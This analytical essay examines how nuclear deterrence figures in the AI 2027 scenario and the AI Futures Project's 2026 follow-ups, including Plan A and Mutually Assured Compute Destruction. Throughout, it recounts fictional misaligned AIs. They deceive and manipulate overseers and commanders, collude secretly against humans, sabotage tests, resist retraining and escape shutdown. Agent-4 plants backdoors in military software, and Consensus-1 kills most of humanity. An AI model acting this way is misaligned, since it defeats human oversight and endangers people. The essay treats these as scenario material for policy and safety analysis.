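The US administration would rather widen its lead than negotiate. It asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort, and Chinese diplomats raise arms control without success. China has only about 10% of the world's AI computing power, against 70% for American companies, so it has more reason to want limits.

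AI 2027 doesn't mention one danger of the attack plan. About 60% of China's AI computing power is in a special zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Bombing the zone would mean dropping bombs next to working reactors, and Beijing might not see that as a limited strike on computers.

In October, OpenBrain's safety researchers report signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. An Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into its two endings at the vote.

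### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. The Chinese leader understands that advanced AI could soon let the United States bring about regime change in China, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees to carry on.

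Oddly, AI 2027 doesn't describe China threatening war at this point in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, China considers war a month later, when US and Chinese AIs are about equally capable. China is in more immediate trouble in the race ending, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why it would be calmer there.

The threat of a nuclear first strike comes up in 2028, when Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons. Agent-5 lists drones, robots, hypersonic missiles, interceptors and an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike", and promises weapons that can resist whatever China produces. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and bring Agent-5 further into the armed forces. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs are making the same argument about America.

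Just before the warning, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, agree to support each other's interests against the humans, without the commanders' knowledge. AI 2027 never shows either government planning a first strike, and it leaves unclear how much of what Agent-5 describes is real. But the fear of a first strike is useful to both AIs because it gets them factories. The two countries set up special economic zones where AI directs production without the usual regulations, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

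Each country then builds weapons to meet the threat its AI has described, so the warning partly comes true. This is one of the more believable parts of the plot, because the United States armed itself against an imaginary missile gap around 1960.

### What the listed weapons could reach

The most specific nuclear passage in AI 2027 is in a footnote to Agent-5's promise. It gives five ideas for new weapons and calls the list very incomplete. The right-hand column below lists what each weapon might do to a nuclear arsenal. AI 2027 itself discusses this only for the undersea drones.

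| Idea | Purpose in the footnote | Possible use against a nuclear arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea drones, perhaps a few thousand | Find and tail enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack all at once | Destroy the second strike at sea |
| Small autonomous kamikaze drones | Attack data centres and military bases in swarms, after spies smuggle them to within a few kilometres | Hit bombers and mobile launchers parked at their bases, but probably not missiles in silos |
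| Agent-5 as intelligence analyst | Study each piece of data that the United States already collects more closely | Help locate mobile launchers |
| Agent-5 in command and control | Outperform every other strategist in wargames and simulations | Coordinate an attack on many targets |
| Agent-5 as spy and spy-catcher | Hack, recruit sources, watch people and interrogate them | Possibly disrupt launch orders |

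AI 2027 presents this list as weapons that are supposed to resist China, but a disarming strike might begin with sinking a rival's missile submarines. A government might want the drones only to limit the damage if China attacked. The Chinese navy could not know that. If it noticed drones following its submarines, it would have good evidence for the American first strike that China's own AIs were warning about.

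The footnote's list also leaves large gaps, because nothing in it deals directly with silos or launch on warning. An attacker would have to suppress launch on warning at the same time as sinking submarines, as AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out.

Those gaps matter a lot against China, which has six missile submarines and keeps most of its warheads for missiles on land. The drones could sink all six submarines and still leave hundreds of warheads untouched. The same drones might be enough against Britain, which relies entirely on submarines.

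The footnote presents its list only as ideas, and doesn't explain how a drone would find a quiet submarine or keep up with it. That would be a lot of detail for a footnote in a story, but this footnote is the closest *AI 2027* comes to explaining how anyone could eliminate a second-strike capability.

### The sham peace of 2029

By 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. They also have new interceptors for intercontinental missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept.

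AI 2027 doesn't say whether the interceptors can stop the new missiles, though deterrence depends on it. If the missiles can still get through, each country can destroy the other much as it could in 2025. If one country's interceptors can stop most of them, that country may be close to safe from retaliation, and the other has a reason to fire before the gap widens. The undersea drones don't reappear here, so it isn't clear that either country built them.

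The arms race stops when the superintelligences suggest that both countries replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want both America and China to flourish. Both countries swap their old chips for new ones under international monitoring. In reality, Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, which would rather not fight each other. The agreement ends the build-up of new weapons, but AI 2027 doesn't mention either country giving up any warheads, missiles or submarines it already has.

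In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread silently until almost everyone carries them, and then a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few who escaped infection, among them "sailors on submarines". Some of those sailors would presumably be on missile submarines, with their warheads still aboard. The authors mention them only as people who were out of reach of the disease, and no country fires a nuclear weapon. (In 2027, Agent-5 had put off an open coup partly because humans still had such weapons.)

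### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new series of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4. Humans can read the reasoning of the first two. OpenBrain loses its technical lead as a result. To compensate, the government has it buy most of the computing power of the other leading American AI companies, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's.

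China can see what that advantage will eventually do, so in December 2027 it wants both countries to slow down, and it considers going to war if it can't get an agreement. *AI 2027* adds that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. A footnote describes *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, as arguing that the logic of mutual assured destruction partly applies to AGI.

AI 2027 doesn't specify what kind of war China has in mind. An invasion of Taiwan would threaten the factories that make more than 80% of American AI chips, but it wouldn't affect the chips OpenBrain already has. Only an attack on American data centres would quickly reduce OpenBrain's advantage, and that would mean striking the territory of a nuclear power. Each country is already using cyberattacks to sabotage the other's AI projects, and American attacks slow DeepCent by about 25%. China tolerates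 this, much as nuclear powers tolerate a good deal of hostile activity today.

Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project, an international regulator and war, but the two governments do nothing. Neither wants to appear to give in, and neither believes technical checks could guarantee the other's honesty.

The threat of nuclear war becomes explicit in February 2028. By then Safer-3 is better than the top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, and American leaders ask it how to proceed. It describes three strategies:

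- **Hold back.** If China lets its own AIs improve themselves and puts them to work in its economy and armed forces, it will end up with an overwhelming advantage.
- **Race hard.** The United States could eventually crush China militarily or destroy it from within "without firing a shot". But China might realise what was happening and start a war to prevent it, possibly a nuclear one, and it is already making vague threats to that effect.
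- **Make a deal.** Each country would get most of what it wants, avoid the risk of war and have more time to handle the arrival of advanced AI.

The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". Both countries start converting their factories to make robots, and Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures". By May the new factories are producing many kinds of drones and missiles. AI 2027 never describes anyone using them, against nuclear forces or anything else. In October, video games and films give horrifying depictions of the war that didn't happen.

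### The deal behind China's back

Safer-4, the first superintelligence in this ending, arrives in April. At a summit in June, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse to hand the model over for inspection, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it effectively runs security at China's data centres, but the two sides make no further progress.

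In July of the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China at all, as the Americans suspected. It wants computing power and resources so that it can pursue research forever. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet in exchange for a few per cent more of those resources.

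They also write a decoy treaty for the public, which gives both countries almost everything they want. Both governments accept it, but only the White House knows about the real bargain. The countries begin replacing their chips, and tensions ease.

Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. A bloodless coup, aided by drones, is followed by democratic elections. Similar events happen in other countries, and the result is a federal world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. *AI 2027* last mentions nuclear weapons in February 2028, when the President decides to race. It doesn't say who holds China's warheads during or after the coup.

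### How the treaty takes the place of a disarming strike

Both endings reach a deal before any war, so AI 2027 does not have to say whether the new weapons would work. Nobody attacks a submarine or fires at a missile. In the slowdown ending, the leader, the United States, still gets what a disarming strike would offer, because it overthrows the government of a nuclear power and suffers no retaliation.

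The treaty does this through chips, designed by the two AIs, that can run only Consensus-1, which puts enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order and any attempt to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their existing chips with these, at about the same pace. Once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win "a tough civil war" against its own machines. In an example from an appendix, a country that breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its opponent's.

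Unlike a disarming strike, this treaty leaves China's weapons intact but takes away its control over its armed forces. China gets little warning because it believes it is signing a fair peace and installs the new chips itself.

The claim about civil war is convincing for robots and drones, which can't operate without AI, but less so for nuclear missiles. A launch needs valid orders, working equipment and a small number of people, and it can be over in minutes, long before a civil war is decided. China's missile forces could in principle still launch without advanced AI, as they can today.

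The gap might close if DeepCent-2 or Consensus-1 controlled China's nuclear command system. DeepCent-2 is part of the Chinese military by June 2028, but AI 2027 doesn't say whether that includes nuclear forces. If it does, China has given the AI the access that a foreign hacker would find hardest to get. Otherwise, the Chinese leader still has his nuclear weapons when the protests begin.

He might decide not to use them even then. The immediate threat comes from his own citizens and machines, and destroying American cities would not put the party back in power. He would also have to be sure that the United States was behind the coup, which the secret bargain hides. Amodei later described the same danger in general terms, as a takeover with no clear moment for a nuclear response. This is a reasonable explanation for why China does not launch its missiles, but AI 2027 does not state it.

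None of the 23 appendices to AI 2027 mentions nuclear weapons. One describes four ways to verify an agreement between the United States and China: spying, switching off AI chips, fitting chips with tamper-resistant monitors, and AI-powered lie detection. All four are meant for checking on AI development, and AI 2027 doesn't suggest using any of them to count warheads or inspect missile bases. In the scenario, diplomats look to past nuclear treaties in August 2027 as a model for controlling AI. The treaty they eventually get covers AI and, as far as the scenario describes, leaves existing nuclear weapons in place.

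Both deals also require DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, to betray China. If it had been loyal, Safer-4 would have faced an extremely capable negotiator that could assess the value of China's nuclear weapons. The result might have been an honest compromise or the war that China was considering in December.

### Is the President's bet argued for?

AI 2027 describes the President's reasoning in February 2028 in a single sentence. He thinks that perhaps China won't go to war after all, and that if it does, "a deal can probably be made before it goes nuclear".

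AI 2027 gives no reasons for either half of this. The President consults his advisers and the Oversight Committee, but AI 2027 doesn't include their advice, Safer-3's recommendation, or Safer-3's estimate of the risk. The omission is strange because 400,000 copies of Safer-3 are running at 75 times human speed, preparing reports on the 100 questions its users are most likely to ask. The chance of a nuclear war with China should be near the top of that list.

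Suppose the President thought there was a 20% chance that China would fight, and a 25% chance that a war would go nuclear before anyone could make a deal. He would then be accepting a 5% risk of nuclear war. But if China went to war because it expected to lose everything, including its nuclear deterrent, it would have less reason to hold its warheads back. If that raised the chance of a war going nuclear to 50%, the overall risk would double to 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the President's sentence would sound much the same whether the risk was 1% or ten times that.

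The timing makes the bet worse because the American robot factories are only starting up in February 2028, and Beijing can see this happening. *ai takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if a new technology promises to eliminate a rival's second strike, some states may have an incentive to start a war before the technology is ready. It also suggests that fast progress will leave governments with more private information about what they can build, which could make war more likely.

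Some arguments support the President's optimism. China would also be risking its own destruction, and nuclear powers have so far stopped their conflicts short of nuclear war. A plan to undermine China from within might also never give Beijing a good moment to fight. These arguments make the bet less reckless, but they don't explain why he turned down a deal that Safer-3 had described as avoiding the risk of war.

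The bet succeeds, though for reasons largely unrelated to his own. DeepCent-2 betrays China and offers it an attractive treaty, so China doesn't fight. Nothing in the February chapter suggests that anyone in Washington was counting on this.

AI 2027 therefore describes the bet without arguing for it. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since presidents do sometimes gamble on thin reasoning, and AI 2027 states in two appendices that its authors don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. But a forecast still needs some evidence that a president would choose this way. The only evidence here is a footnote to the slogan, which quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen proposing "We win, they lose" as a strategy. The quote shows that an influential person talks like this, but not that a president who had just heard a warning about nuclear war would act on it.

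### What critics and the authors have said since

The sharpest criticism of this part of the plot comes from a reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine, who calls the President's behaviour "extremely unrealistic" as an account of how great powers think about strategic stability. He argues that both sides want to preserve a balance and move their competition away from nuclear brinkmanship. In his view, even a false belief that one side was about to gain a decisive advantage would frighten everyone, so nobody would be "jubilant" at the prospect, as the Oversight Committee is.

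The review mixes passages from both endings. The jubilant committee appears in the race ending, where Agent-5, a superintelligence, manipulates its members with carefully prepared evidence. The President's bet comes from the slowdown ending, where the AI advising him is honest and warns him about nuclear war. The criticism works better against the passage about the President's bet, because Agent-5's deception could explain the committee's jubilation.

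The reviewer also makes great powers sound more restrained than they have been. Damage limitation has long been American policy, and in 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences for 30 years. American presidents have been willing to weaken a rival's deterrent somewhat, but none has openly set out to crush a nuclear power within a year or two, so the President's choice would still be a large break with the past.

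*ai 2027 thoughts*, a review on the forum LessWrong, makes a second complaint, that the scenario does little to justify its assumption that a fairly small lead in AI would be enough for a group to conquer the world. The reviewer thinks the authors were probably wise not to try, since earlier debates on the subject had been unproductive. But the lack of justification is a real weakness on nuclear weapons, because Safer-3 tells the President that the United States could eventually crush China by force, and the authors never explain how it would avoid retaliation.

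Kokotajlo later gave part of an argument in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him about the fears behind the arms race. Kokotajlo imagined that two countries both have superintelligence, but one keeps it locked up while the other uses it throughout its economy and armed forces. After about a year, he said, the second country would have complete technological dominance. It might also be able to undermine American nuclear deterrence, perhaps by shooting missiles down with "fancy new laser arrays". He said it was "sticking your head in the sand" to think that an army of superintelligences couldn't find some way to do this, given a year, plenty of money and no red tape.

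He told Douthat that it was hard to predict what the weapons would be, and his example has changed from undersea drones to lasers. His confidence, like Aschenbrenner's, seems to rest more on the belief that superintelligence would find some method than on any particular weapon. The interview also describes one country using superintelligence alone for a year, which never happens in *AI 2027*. In both endings the two countries build up at the same time, with the Chinese AI at most a few months behind.

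Even so, the argument supports the fear of a first strike better than the President's confidence, because a modest chance of success is enough to frighten the defender but not to reassure the attacker. The same is true of Amodei's warning. Kokotajlo agreed with Douthat that each side would worry about the other striking first, as in the darkest days of the Cold War.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes true superintelligence as a decisive advantage "in the same sense as nukes". He writes that if Russia had no nuclear weapons and learned that America would have them next year, it could either surrender or try a desperate gamble to destroy the American programme. Similarly, China might consider attacking American data centres if America were on track to reach superintelligence three months before it. Alexander thinks the leader would be tempted to use its advantage at once,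 perhaps for a bloodless regime change, which is roughly what happens to China in 2030. In the best case, everyone would see the danger early and make a deal.

The comparison explains why China might panic. It is less helpful for predicting who would win, because the Russia in Alexander's example has no nuclear weapons and China has about 620 warheads. Superintelligence would give America the same automatic victory only if it also neutralized those warheads, and whether it could do so is disputed.

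Alexander is also less sure than his co-authors about how fast the weapons could arrive. Ford took three years during the Second World War to go from a government request to producing a bomber an hour at its Willow Run factory. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could manage a comparable conversion in one year, but he is sceptical. If he is right, the two countries would spend longer in the dangerous period when each can see the other's new weapons coming but neither has them yet.

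Kokotajlo told Douthat in May 2025 that he now expected the story's events about a year later than its title suggests. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded that September, he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029. A delay of a year or two would leave most of the plot unchanged but give China more time to improve its early-warning system and add to its arsenal.

The team's recommendations have changed more. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' podcast episode with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summed up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, so even the ending in which the President wins his bet now counts as a bad one. The team's new plan starts from the option the President turned down. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the plan centers on a joint system for regulating AI, which a wiser president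 proposes to China before the intelligence explosion begins.

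## What role do nuclear weapons play in the same team's 2026 scenarios?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to ban runaway AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Neither country disarms the other before 2040, when governments give an AI control of the nuclear missiles. Until then, the deal relies on a newer threat, each country's ability to destroy the computers the other has built since signing.

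The plan is a recommendation, but parts of it are predictions. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them. China's behaviour in the 2030s is therefore closer to a forecast than America's. The team gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

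### Why nuclear powers would sign

Kokotajlo lists World War III third among the dangers of superintelligence, after losing control of AI and concentrating power in too few hands. He expects the balance of power to swing wildly towards whichever country reaches superintelligence first, which gives every other country a reason to panic. He argues that even a president who expects to control superintelligence and win every struggle at home should want the deal, because everyone else would be so frightened that the president should still worry about "being destroyed in a nuke or an assassination". In his argument, other countries' nuclear weapons are therefore one reason for the leader to negotiate.

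China would have different reasons for wanting a deal. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently believe time is on their side, and that they will want a deal only if they come to fear losing control of AI or realise they can't catch up. At that point they would find even six months of American superintelligence intolerable.

The deal is supposed to calm both countries by keeping anyone from getting far ahead. AI companies must publish their research, and nobody may let AI systems rapidly improve themselves, so a company or country six months behind stays only six months behind. Kokotajlo says this "mostly prevents" the specific reasons to expect a great-power war while people are building superintelligence.

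But the world keeps building data centres in the meantime, so if the deal broke down after several years, everyone could resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The team proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction to address this problem.

### How Mutually Assured Compute Destruction works

Kokotajlo describes the arrangement in the 80,000 Hours interview. It would work roughly like this:

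1. Both governments declare where their AI chips are, and each lets the other's inspectors check. The team thinks about 99% of the computing power that matters is in large data centres, which are hard to hide.
2. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival can get at them. American ones go in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese troops, and Chinese ones go in Canada, within reach of American troops. The chips also have a kill switch. American chips stop working unless China keeps sending them a code, and Chinese chips need a code from the United States.
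3. The deal fails. One country might start an intelligence explosion and ignore all protests, or stop letting others see its research, or the two might go to war over something else, such as Taiwan.
4. One government stops sending the codes, or sends troops to seize the data centres. The staff inside would presumably wreck their own chips to keep them out of enemy hands.
5. The other government does the same in return, and both countries go back to roughly the computing power they had in 2029.

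Kokotajlo recommends using both methods because politicians might reasonably suspect that someone could hack a kill switch. Troops are cruder but harder to fool.

Nuclear weapons explain the odd choice of locations. A Chinese missile strike on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war. Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be relatively bloodless, an "off-ramp" from such a war. A nuclear threat would be hard to believe over buildings in Mongolia that their own staff had just wrecked. In effect, the plan moves the most alarming machines outside the protection of nuclear deterrence, though Kokotajlo doesn't describe it that way.

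Canada and Mongolia might refuse to host the data centres. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes one reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if the argument for hosting them is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Kokotajlo replies that another country could be chosen instead. He expects some governments to be keen, since hosting would give them money and some leverage over AI.

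### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

Zvi calls the idea a version of MAIM, except that both countries agree in advance to make the sabotage easy. MAIM's threat works differently from that of mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutually Assured Compute Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Cities and the people in them | New data centres, and the parts of the economy that depend on them |
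| Who carries out the threat | A country under nuclear attack | A country that fears its rival's AI, partly through staff who destroy their own chips |
| How fast | Missiles take less than 30 minutes | Quickly if the codes work, but perhaps days if troops have to seize buildings |
| What it costs the country that acts | Perhaps little, if it has already lost its cities | Its own new data centres, which until then are unharmed |
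| When the threat is believable | When survival or territory is at stake | When the rival's AI looks worse than an economic collapse |

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the arrangement would be unstable because vulnerable data centres invite pre-emption, seizure and sabotage, or hasty destruction in a false alarm. Friedman contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive an attack.

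The comparison is a little unfair. In a stable nuclear standoff, the weapons are safe and the cities are exposed. In this scheme, the data centres are exposed as cities would be, and the weapon is the ability to withhold a code, which a first strike would do little to damage. If China switched off America's chips, America could still switch off China's, so neither would gain much by going first unless it had secretly disabled the kill switches on its own chips.

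Friedman's worry about false alarms is harder to answer. A mistake could cost both countries a large part of their economies, though it would kill far fewer people than a mistaken missile launch.

It is also unclear what would count as a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the website GreaterWrong, criticizes the plan for describing the standoff in detail without giving an actual procedure for making decisions. Kokotajlo expects governments to argue case by case. His example is a Chinese company that develops a way for AIs to learn continuously on the job, which might break existing safety techniques. Americans might find this scary, but not enough to destroy everyone's computers, so they would threaten tariffs or a snub at the Olympics instead. A country could exploit the same gap in nuclear deterrence by moving towards superintelligence in steps that are each too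 small to punish.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on a draft of the plan, doubts it. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood that a city piles in its streets while holding back a fire at its gates.

He builds the argument on the team's own numbers. Total computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, then about 100-fold again by 2040. The team estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If it would have taken a year in 2030, the arithmetic goes like this:

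| When the deal fails | Computing power relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | One year |
| 2033 | 100× | 5 × 5 = 25× | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 25 × 25 = 625× | Less than a day |

The last row extrapolates a rough estimate across a 10,000-fold increase, which is too far to take the result literally. Even with the 2033 figure, other governments would have very little time to react. Companies would also have a stock of published but forbidden algorithms, which a cheater could start using almost immediately.

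To stop a country that cheats, other countries would have to notice the violation, destroy the computers and be willing to accept the consequences. Davidson thinks a delay of days in either of the first two steps could let the cheat succeed. The cheat might use millions of expert-level AIs to find holes in the monitoring system, copy its new AI to a safe place, and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Enforcement would be even harder if Europe catches up. Some European data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so Washington would have to trust Beijing to destroy its share, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate without a rival's help.

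He worries most about whether a country would be willing to strike. Fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear attacker, but here it could protect a country that cheats. If China cheated, the United States might not destroy its data centres, because China would then destroy America's.

If the United States broke the deal in 2040, it would have 35% of the world's computing power and China would have 20%, by Davidson's figures. Each country also keeps its pre-deal chips in storage, where the threat doesn't reach them. The United States has 80% of those chips and China has 8%. If China carried out its threat, its computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth, and it would wreck its own economy. Its main remaining reason to do so would be fear that the American AI might escape everyone's control.

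Davidson argues that the countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, since otherwise billions of robots could quickly rebuild everything. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. He suggests that governments might program reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, as the Soviet Union's Perimeter system was meant to do for nuclear retaliation, but it would also make a false alarm much harder to stop.

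Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that the losses are supposed to be enormous, because otherwise governments would destroy each other's computers over a trade dispute. He also thinks detection would be fast, since data centres would publish logs of their research in real time and rival companies would watch them.

Kokotajlo then considers what happens if other countries lose their nerve. A new American president, encouraged by real progress in AI safety, decides to go ahead, and the rest of the world isn't frightened enough to destroy its own economy. He admits that the president would be calling everyone's bluff and that it might end badly. But he thinks it would be better than today's race, because researchers would have had several more years to work on safety. He says other countries would destroy the chips if they thought the United States was about to conquer the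 world.

That last step is the weak one. A frightened China might still decide that destroying the chips would only make it poorer and easier to conquer. It could then turn to its nuclear weapons, with perhaps two weeks to make a threat. Neither man takes the argument that far. Davidson warns that a side that cheated could gain a decisive advantage, but he doesn't say how a new superintelligence would deal with several hundred Chinese warheads.

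Davidson would rather freeze the construction of data centres and chip factories, at least at first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative plan". He prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because spare computing power would help offset the lower efficiency of safer AI. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than more copies of a familiar kind. Davidson's version would give nuclear powers more warning if the deal failed, because a country would need time to build more factories and data centres, and its rivals could watch it build them.

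### The arsenals in the 2030s

Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten doesn't mention any limit on warheads, missile defences or submarine hunting during the decade of the deal. He does see that growth could upset the military balance. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, he writes, America would be nine times bigger after ten years and "could easily crush its rival". (The sum is 1.25 multiplied by itself ten times, which comes to 9.3, and it assumes that they start out equal.)

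The plan handles this much as it handles chips. Countries confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that everyone monitors, and they cap growth at one doubling a year.

Equal growth keeps America from outgrowing China, but it doesn't guarantee that either could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. An economy that doubled every year would be 128 times larger after seven years. A government that spent the same share of its income on undersea sensors and missile interceptors could then afford 128 times as many, while its rival could afford 128 times as many missiles and decoys. Whether deterrence survived would depend on whether the sensors and interceptors were easier to build than the missiles and decoys. Inspectors in the zones might at least notice a factory building submarine-hunting drones. Alexander mentions monitoring for biological weapons, but not for weapons that could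 threaten a nuclear deterrent.

The deal also ranks countries by their computing power rather than their warheads. Alexander says every country except the United States and China would join as a "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observer, because no other country can do much with AI. Russia would be an observer despite its warheads. Kokotajlo wants the major powers to be able to destroy the new data centres and would probably leave North Korea out, but he expects complicated negotiations over who gets that power. A nuclear state refused a kill switch would still have missiles that could reach a data centre.

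Alexander and Kokotajlo draw different lessons from nuclear history. Alexander cites the START agreements between Washington and Moscow and the nuclear deal with Iran. The START agreements lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The Iran deal barely lasted two years. He concludes that an AI deal won't last fifty years either, so governments should aim to finish within a decade or two. Kokotajlo thinks the nuclear comparison is limited, because a country's warheads are very unlikely to turn on it and a president can't use them to become a dictator at home. He prefers a comparison with the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which hundreds of officials who didn't trust each other worked together every day.

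Alexander also counts nuclear war among the risks of delaying AI, because he thinks aligned AI could prevent it. If the chance of a nuclear war were 0.5% a year (an invented figure), a ten-year delay would carry a risk of about 5%, and a hundred-year delay about 39%. He worries much less about this than about dangerous AI in the next five years, and thinks a delay of decades is justified but a delay of centuries is not.

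Kokotajlo grants that if the deal collapses, destroying the data centres "still could lead to World War III", but he thinks the world would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. That is plausible if today's race is as dangerous as he believes. For someone who thinks the race would probably turn out fine, Davidson's table is a strong reason to disagree with him.

The team has also played about ten war games that begin with the two countries agreeing in principle to something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the hundred or so other games. Kokotajlo describes failures in which a new government lifts the restrictions and a misaligned AI takes over, or an American president becomes a dictator and divides the world with Xi Jinping. He doesn't mention any game ending in nuclear war, but ten or so games are too few to judge the risk well.

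### Handing over the missiles

Around 2040, once researchers are very certain that their AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs final control over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader still make everyday decisions. But if somebody attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear weapons "for no reason", the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

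These AIs are about as capable as the best human experts but not yet superintelligent. In principle, they could look after the missiles for decades before anyone built something smarter. The story moves on to superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the narrative.

A veto of this kind would be a real safeguard, because an American president can currently order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. But deterrence depends on what the AI would do after a real attack, which is a harder question. If the AI would retaliate, people have given a machine the power to kill millions. If a rival knew that it would refuse, the rival could attack without fear of retaliation, unless an equally restrained AI controlled the rival's missiles too.

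The handover is therefore safest if all the nuclear powers do it at about the same time, but Alexander doesn't describe the order they would follow. He also thinks countries might give their AIs different values and leave the AIs to bargain over any conflicts. An American and a Chinese AI could both be perfectly aligned with their own governments and still disagree about when to fire.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never let AI decide on a nuclear launch, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree on this because neither would have considered it anyway. The article also predicts a public outcry if leaders tried. This seems right about today's politicians, but the objection is weaker against Alexander, who imagines leaders who have relied on trustworthy AI advice for years. Still, his scenario requires the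 leaders of rival nuclear states to change their minds too.

In this 2026 scenario, governments knowingly give up control of their armed forces after years of safety research, whereas in *AI 2027* Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart tricked them into it. Alexander says explicitly that this includes nuclear missiles. If this worked, nuclear deterrence would end by consent, without any country needing to carry out a disarming strike.

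### A nuclear threat in a world of competing AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) appeared before Plan A and is closer to a forecast. Steven wrote it with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland as a variation on *AI 2027*. In this version, two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, and the misaligned Agent-4 escapes when the government orders its shutdown.

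Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online in November 2027 and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries begin using it, including the nuclear powers Russia, India and Pakistan. Many of them let it direct drone swarms and cruise missiles. In countries that don't, it plants back doors in any military software it can reach. Its secret ally Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI, gains control of much of China's military technology.

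Neither AI gets hold of any nuclear weapons. A footnote adds that they have not managed to compromise "any nation's nuclear command systems". Steven doesn't say why, though the isolation of those systems would be a reasonable explanation. The assumption matters a great deal to the plot, because the AIs could start a war between humans far more easily if they could launch missiles themselves. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight each other.

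In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China then warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore them, as the President did in *AI 2027*. Elara-3, an American AI that really is aligned, talks them out of it. It says dismissing such threats might normally be rational, but that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of them and don't fear retaliation as humans do. Both AIs expect to become irrelevant if the United States keeps its lead, so they are willing to risk destruction for a chance at controlling the world.

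Elara-3's advice is sensible, but the footnote weakens the reasoning. If the AIs can't give a launch order, the decision still belongs to Russian and Chinese leaders, who have good reason to fear retaliation. The AIs could mislead those leaders or start a conventional war that escalated. Both possibilities are frightening, but they are different from an AI with no fear of death holding the launch codes.

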